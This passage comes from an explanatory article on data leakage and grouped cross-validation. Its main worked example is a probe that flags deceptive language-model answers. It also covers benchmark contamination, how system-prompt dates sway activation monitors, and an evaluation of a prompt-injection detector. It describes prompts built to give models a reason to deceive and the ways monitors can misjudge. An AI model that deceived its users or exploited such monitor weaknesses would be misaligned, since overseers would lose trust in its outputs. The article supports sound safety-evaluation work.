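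The researchers then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of 400 of the papers. On these, the accuracy of three models fell by 0.7 to 2.3 points after the cut-off. On abstracts from an earlier collection, the accuracy of three other models fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points. The drops are small, and the difficulty of the papers may have changed over time. But Zhang and colleagues also had a language model reword a set of programming problems on which accuracy had clearly dropped, and the drop largely disappeared even though the solutions stayed the same.

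Zhang and colleagues' final experiment used 40 papers known to be in the training data of OLMo2-7B, whose developers publish that data. The researchers estimated how strongly each of 10,000 training documents influenced the model's answers. The source paper ranked as the most influential document for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of those written by a language model. A safety tool that performs equally well on test material from before and after its training cut-off may therefore still have trained on the earlier material, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

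*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) provides more direct evidence of contamination. It tested four base models, which are language models that have not yet been trained to be assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote other questions from the same test set, with their answers, although none of these appeared in the input.

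ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of the programming problems in HumanEval and 80.1% of the mathematics problems in GSM8K, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% and 0.8%. When the researchers marked every reproduced question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. This adjustment is harsh, because a model might have solved some of those questions without having seen them.

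But a low reproduction rate doesn't prove that a benchmark is clean. ERNIE reproduced only 6.1% of HumanEval+, which has the same problems as HumanEval but different reference solutions. The test counts a problem only if the model writes both the question and the reference solution exactly, so it missed nearly all of the overlap.

None of the 20 benchmarks is a safety dataset, and the effect on safety tools is harder to predict. Overlap without the test labels raised scores in protein modelling, but apparently not for Skywork's reward models. A harmful prompt's label can also leak if the pretraining data includes the name of the prompt's dataset.

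### Reward models and probes

No one seems to have published a temporal test of reward models, in which the model trains on preferences from before a date and is scored on later ones. The same is probably true of deception probes. RewardBench 2 is not a substitute for such a test, because it changed the format and subjects as well as the prompts.

A temporal test of a probe would also need to account for the date in the system prompt. Many language models receive the current date there, usually without the user's knowledge, and Zahran and colleagues found that changing it alters the models' behaviour. Across six models and four benchmarks, a median of 6.6% of answers switched between right and wrong when the date changed from one plausible day to another. The date also affected whether a monitor that reads activations raised an alarm.

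A probe's score could therefore change between two test days even if every user prompt stayed the same. Worse, if a researcher records activations for honest answers on one day and deceptive answers on another, the date predicts the label. Using the same date in every system prompt removes both problems, but none of the eleven evaluation tools that Zahran and colleagues examined does this by default.

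## Choosing the unit for a new safety dataset: a worked example

Suppose a developer has collected data to train a probe that flags deceptive answers. The data cover 12 scenarios that give a language model a reason to deceive, such as selling a car with a hidden fault. Five templates present each scenario in different words, which makes 60 prompts. Four language models each answer every prompt 25 times, so there are 12 × 5 × 4 × 25 = 6,000 answers, and human raters judge about half of them deceptive. The developer runs every answer through a fifth language model and trains the probe on that model's activations, so one probe can assess answers from the other four.

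### From the claim to the unit

Before splitting anything, the developer should write down the claim that the score is meant to support, including what will be new when the probe is in use. Three possible claims need three different splits:

| The probe will work on | Hold out | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| New samples from the same prompts and models | 5 of the 25 samples in each combination | 4,800 | 1,200 |
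| New scenarios, same models | 3 of the 12 scenarios | 4,500 | 1,500 |
| A new model, same scenarios | 1 of the 4 models | 4,500 | 1,500 |

The first claim is narrow but can be useful, for example if the developer wants the probe to label further answers to the same 60 prompts and save the cost of raters. Those answers will come from familiar scenarios and will sometimes repeat old ones word for word, so a random split within each combination gives a fair estimate. The same split would give too high an estimate for the other two claims. Repeating it would not fix this because, as Baygin and colleagues point out, repetition makes a score more stable but the test is still on known subjects.

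The next step is to list everything else that will differ between training and use. Under every split in the table, all five templates appear in both the training and test sets, so none of the scores supports a claim about new wording. The language of the conversation or the date in the system prompt may change too. If the dataset contains only one language, no split can test the effect of adding another.

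Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) built a real dataset of this kind for *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*. They wrote stories about responsibility and blame from 11 templates covering eight scenario types, then trained probes to detect, for instance, whether a character had acted intentionally. They held out one scenario type at a time, with all its variants. They also retold real stories from Reddit, which have no templates, and split those into random folds. Random splitting is reasonable here as long as the two questions they asked about each story stay in the same fold, because both share the story and the character's labels. Since the stories exist in Chinese and English, the researchers trained separate probes for each language to keep translations of test stories out of the training set.

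### Near-duplicates across groups

Holding out scenarios doesn't guarantee that the test answers are new, because a stock reply such as "Everything is in order" can occur in several scenarios. *Gate AI* combines known groups with measured similarity. It cuts each prompt into overlapping five-character pieces and links two prompts if they share at least about 80% of their distinct pieces. It also links rows that come from the same original prompt. All rows connected by a chain of links become one group.

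In a small dataset, chains can link every scenario. If the same stock reply occurs in all 12 scenarios, this rule merges them into a single group and no split is possible. The developer could leave such replies out of the linking and report the probe's accuracy on them separately. The method also misses paraphrases and translations, as the preprint acknowledges. For a probe, comparing the activations is also worthwhile, since Zolfaghari found identical vectors on both sides of a random split.

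Grouping by scenario is stricter than necessary if copied text is the only concern. *Stratified cross-validation for unbiased and privacy-preserving federated learning* (2020) found in simulations that keeping duplicates together removes the optimistic bias but can add a pessimistic one if the folds end up differing from each other. It recommends assigning folds by something duplicates share that is otherwise almost unrelated to the data, such as a code computed from a patient's date of birth. The developer could compute a code from the text of each answer, which would keep exact copies together and leave all 12 scenarios in every fold.

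### Holding out scenarios and a model together

A probe may have to deal with new scenarios and a new model at the same time. To test this, the developer holds out three scenarios and one model, which divides the answers into four cells:

| | 3 training models | 1 held-out model |
|---|---|---|
| 9 training scenarios | 3,375 (training) | 1,125 (set aside) |
| 3 held-out scenarios | 1,125 (set aside) | 375 (test) |

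The 2,250 answers set aside cannot go into training, because each comes from a test scenario or from the test model. The developer can still score them separately, as with classes of protein pairs, to see whether the new scenarios or the new model lowers performance.

Dividing the scenarios into four blocks of three gives 16 such splits, one for each combination of a block and a model. Every answer then appears in exactly one test set. Holding out a template as well would leave 2,700 training answers and only 75 test answers in each split.

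### Choosing the layer and threshold

The developer also has to decide which layer of the language model the probe reads and what score counts as deceptive. Both choices should use only the training cell, so the developer splits it again in the same way. Each of the nine inner splits holds out three of the cell's nine scenarios and one of its three models, leaving 6 × 5 × 2 × 25 = 1,500 answers for training and 375 for validation. The developer picks the layer with the best average validation score, sets the threshold on the validation answers, retrains on all 3,375 answers in the training cell, and only then scores the 375 test answers.

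Baygin and colleagues give the number of training runs as Kₒ(KᵢL + 1), where Kₒ is the number of outer splits, Kᵢ the number of inner splits and L the number of candidate settings. With eight candidate layers, the total is 16 × (9 × 8 + 1) = 1,168 runs. This is practical for linear probes but may not be for a fine-tuned language model, for which the developer could use fewer splits.

The inner split needs the same unit as the outer one. If it were random, the developer might choose the layer that best identifies familiar scenarios. *Gate AI* uses 15% of each fold's training prompts to choose the threshold and decide when to stop training. It describes them as balanced by label but doesn't mention grouping, so near-copies of them may remain in the prompts used for training.

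Choosing features before splitting the data can inflate scores far more. Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, predicted Parkinson's disease from 22,277 measurements of gene activity in the blood of 59 people. The AUROC was 0.998 when they used everyone's data to pick the 50 measurements most strongly related to the diagnosis, but 0.711 when they picked them within each training fold. When they instead picked the 50 most variable measurements, which requires no labels, using everyone's data made almost no difference.

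Steps that ignore the labels aren't always safe, though. *Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection* (2026) describes a detector of network traffic between malware and its controllers. One feature was how often each connection's technical fingerprint occurred. Counting fingerprints across the whole dataset instead of the training fold raised F1 by 0.28, because some fingerprints appeared almost only in malicious traffic. The safest rule for the deception dataset is to fit every step, including scaling and feature selection, on the training cell alone.

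### The price in precision

Holding out whole groups makes a score less precise, because answers from one scenario tend to be right or wrong together. For n test examples in groups of m, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation within groups, here in whether the classifier is right. If ρ is 0, every example counts in full. If ρ is 1, each group counts as a single example.

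The earlier set of 1,000 prompts from 40 templates has 25 prompts per template. If ρ is 0.5, the effective sample size is 1,000 / 13, or about 77. At 90% accuracy, the standard error rises from 0.9 percentage points to 3.4, so the 95% margin of error grows from about 2 points to nearly 7.

The 375 test answers come from three scenarios, with 125 answers each. Even if ρ is only 0.1, they give as much information as about 28 independent answers, and the standard error at 90% accuracy is 5.7 points. Doubling the number of held-out scenarios would raise the effective sample size to 56, while doubling the number of samples per combination would raise it only to 29, so a developer with money for more data should usually spend it on new scenarios.

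Baygin and colleagues apply a stricter rule. They count 600 brain recordings from 30 people as 30 independent units when the claim is about new people, which is what the formula gives if ρ is 1. The true effective size is larger if the model gets some of a person's recordings right and others wrong.

The value of ρ varies a great deal between datasets. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated ordinary and clustered standard errors for language models on three benchmarks. The clustered version allows for correlation within groups, such as questions about the same passage or translations of the same question. The last column below applies the formula above to Miller's figures and is approximate, because some groups are larger than others:

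| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary error | Clustered error | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 0.5 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 0.3 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.1 |

The clustered standard error doesn't require an estimate of ρ. If sᵢ is the score on question i and s̄ is the mean score, it is

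√(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)),

where SE is the ordinary standard error and the sum runs over all pairs of different questions in the same group, counting each pair in both orders. If questions in a group tend to be above or below the mean together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library that provides such calculations for language-model evaluations.

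The formula needs many groups. If every test answer came from one scenario, the deviations from the mean would cancel out and the formula would give an error of almost zero. The error it gives is also likely to be too small with three scenarios, or even 12.

Another method is to resample whole groups. The developer first collects the test predictions from all 16 splits, so that every answer has one. The developer then draws 12 times at random from the 12 scenarios, allowing repeats, and calculates the accuracy on all the answers in the scenarios drawn, counting a scenario twice if it was drawn twice. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an interval. Resampling only the three held-out scenarios of a single split would be nearly useless, because there are only ten possible combinations.

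Resampling scenarios shows how much the score might change with other scenarios, but it keeps the same four models. Four is too few for a reliable interval on performance with new models, so the developer would do better to publish each model's score. *Gate AI* resamples single prompts within each benchmark and label, which treats near-copies as independent. Its intervals therefore give little information about how the detector would perform on a new source of attacks.

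A comparison of two probes can be more precise than either probe's score. Miller recommends calculating the difference on each question, since questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. In one of Miller's examples, detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time takes about 969 independent questions. If the questions came in groups of 25 and the differences had a correlation of 0.5 within groups, it would take about 12,600 questions.

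### Measuring the split gap fairly

A developer may also want to know how much a random split would have inflated the score. Datta and Miranda Soberanis show how easily other differences between the splitting procedures can distort this measurement. They used 195 voice recordings from 32 people, 24 of whom had Parkinson's disease. In their first comparison, the AUROC was 0.892 under random splits and 0.780 when they held out whole people. But the two procedures also differed in class weighting and the share of data held out, and when holding out whole people, they divided them into folds in only one way.

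When they repeated both procedures ten times and changed only the grouping, the scores were 0.892 and 0.693, a gap of 0.20, up from 0.11. Resampling by person gave a 95% interval of 0.09 to 0.33 for the larger gap, so its size is still very uncertain.

For the deception dataset, the developer can keep the 375 test answers fixed and change only the training set. The strict probe trains on the 3,375 answers from other scenarios and models. For the comparison, the developer sets aside five samples from each test combination, 75 answers in total, and draws 3,375 training answers at random from the other 5,925. The developer does this five times, setting aside different samples each time, so that each of the 375 test answers is tested with a probe that may have trained on other answers from the same combination.

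The random training sets still have more variety, because they draw on 12 scenarios and four models instead of nine and three. The developer can remove this advantage by drawing the random sets from only nine scenarios and three models, including those used in the test. That leaves 3,300 answers after setting aside the 75, so the developer must also cut the strict training set to 3,300.

Both training sets should also contain the same share of deceptive answers. If three held-out scenarios are 80% deceptive in a dataset that is half deceptive, the other nine are only 40% deceptive. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) warns that such shifts can bias scores. For example, suppose we hold out one answer at a time from a set of ten deceptive and ten honest answers, and our "classifier" just outputs the share of deceptive answers in its training set. Each deceptive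 answer scores 9/19 and each honest one 10/19, so the pooled AUC is 0, although a classifier that uses nothing from the answers themselves should get 0.5. The paper's remedy is to remove some training examples so that every training set has the same balance.

One split is not enough, but repeating a grouped split can fail without warning. Datta and Miranda Soberanis shuffled their rows ten times before using GroupKFold, a function in the software library scikit-learn, and got the same folds every time because the function assigns groups by size, regardless of row order. All 12 scenarios here are the same size, and the order in which software handles such ties can vary between computers. In the voice data, the order of ties alone moved the AUROC between 0.76 and 0.81. The developer should assign scenarios to blocks at random and check that the repeats differ.

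*Gate AI*, a preprint by the vendor Constellation Network about its own detector, follows some of these rules. It tests the same model and features twice on 12,111 prompts from 16 benchmarks, first with random folds and then with grouped folds, both balanced by label. An earlier version didn't balance the grouped folds. The developers changed this because the gap between the random and grouped results reflected class imbalance as well as leakage.

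The text defines the gap in F1 but gives no value for it. A small gap would be weak evidence anyway. Every prompt fit in one row, so the only groups are sets of near-copies, and the comparison can't show how the detector handles an unfamiliar source. The preprint calls the gap uninformative when there are no groups to keep together. *GRADE* (2026) makes the same point about records of AI agents at work. It compared random and grouped folds on six collections, but only the three in which agents had attempted the same tasks repeatedly could reveal leakage.

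Holding out whole benchmarks is a more demanding test than using random folds. Constellation Network's *Gate AI on the Public Prompt-Injection Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the detector's F1 was 94.6% on held-out benchmarks, compared with 97.4% under random folds. The drop looks small partly because about 73% of the prompts are attacks, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 84%. The detector's lead over that baseline shrank by about a fifth. The vendor retrained only the final stage of the detector for this test, so if the earlier stages had trained on the held-out benchmark, the test would understate the drop.

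The preprint also treats a test with shuffled labels as evidence against leakage. It compares the detector's existing predictions with the shuffled labels and finds an AUC of 0.515. But any predictions would score close to 0.5 against shuffled labels, whether or not there was leakage. The blog post says instead that the vendor retrained the final stage on shuffled labels. That test wouldn't reveal near-copies either, because shuffling gives each copy its own random label.

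In a more useful version for the deception dataset, the developer would randomly label six scenarios deceptive and six honest, give every answer its scenario's label, and retrain the probe under a random split. Accuracy clearly above 50% would show that the probe can recognise scenarios, but not that it relied on them when it trained on the real labels.

### Are whole-group splits too pessimistic?

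The argument for holding out whole scenarios is the same as the argument for holding out whole patients, which Saeb and colleagues made and Max Little disputed. They supported it with simulated patients, which let them measure the true error on ten new patients. Holding out whole patients gave an estimate closer to the true error than random splits did, which greatly underestimated it.

They also reviewed 62 studies that used phones or wearable sensors to predict medical outcomes. In 28 of them, records from the same person could be in both the training and test sets. Among the 47 studies that reported a usable figure, the median error was 5.6% in those that allowed this overlap and 13.0% in those that held out whole people. This is weaker evidence than the simulation, because the tasks in the two groups may have differed in difficulty.

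In the exchange published by Little and colleagues, Little calls the simulation a toy model built to show the problem. Little's objection that held-out people differ in kind from the training data rests on another model. In that model, each record depends on who the person is but not on that person's other records. Little supports this with home voice recordings from people with Parkinson's disease. For the feature examined, each person's recordings had a significantly different distribution from everyone else's, but the average correlation between a person's successive recordings was only 0.06.

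Random splits are still unsafe for claims about new people, despite that low correlation. In the earlier walking-speed example, a classifier could identify a person and output the diagnosis it had learned for them even if their speed varied slightly at random and successive records were uncorrelated. Little's model therefore supports a random split only for the first of the three claims about the deception dataset.

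Little's other objections are stronger. Scores from a few held-out people vary widely, which is the loss of precision calculated above. Holding out people also doesn't remove a misleading feature that runs through the whole dataset. If all the healthy people are younger than the patients, a classifier that detects age will pass the test, and the choice of split may give readers false confidence. The same would happen if prompt format predicted the label in all 12 scenarios. Saeb and colleagues agree that their method can be too optimistic, but because developers who try many versions of a model on the same test people gradually fit the model to those people.

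Datta and Miranda Soberanis also analysed the 5,875 home recordings from 42 people that Little cites. They predicted the severity of each person's disease and measured R², the share of the variation that a model explains. R² was 0.105 under random splits and −0.037 when the model was tested only on people who were not in the training data, so for a new patient the model did no better than guessing the average. A random forest did even worse, at −0.483, and they conclude that the first model did not fail because it was too simple.

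This result does not rule out Little's explanation, which is that the training data lack people similar to the one held out. With only 42 people, that is quite possible. A clinic using this model on new patients should expect poor predictions either way, but if Little is right, recordings from more people might improve them.

*Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation predicts long term survival in Gottingen minipigs* (2021) recommends using both random splits and splits by subject, because random splits overestimate performance and splits by subject underestimate it. Little also suggests trying both, and treating an unexpected difference between the scores as a sign of a misleading feature. Using both makes sense for the deception dataset, but performance in actual use could still fall outside the range between the two scores, since users may bring scenarios unlike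 any of the original 12.
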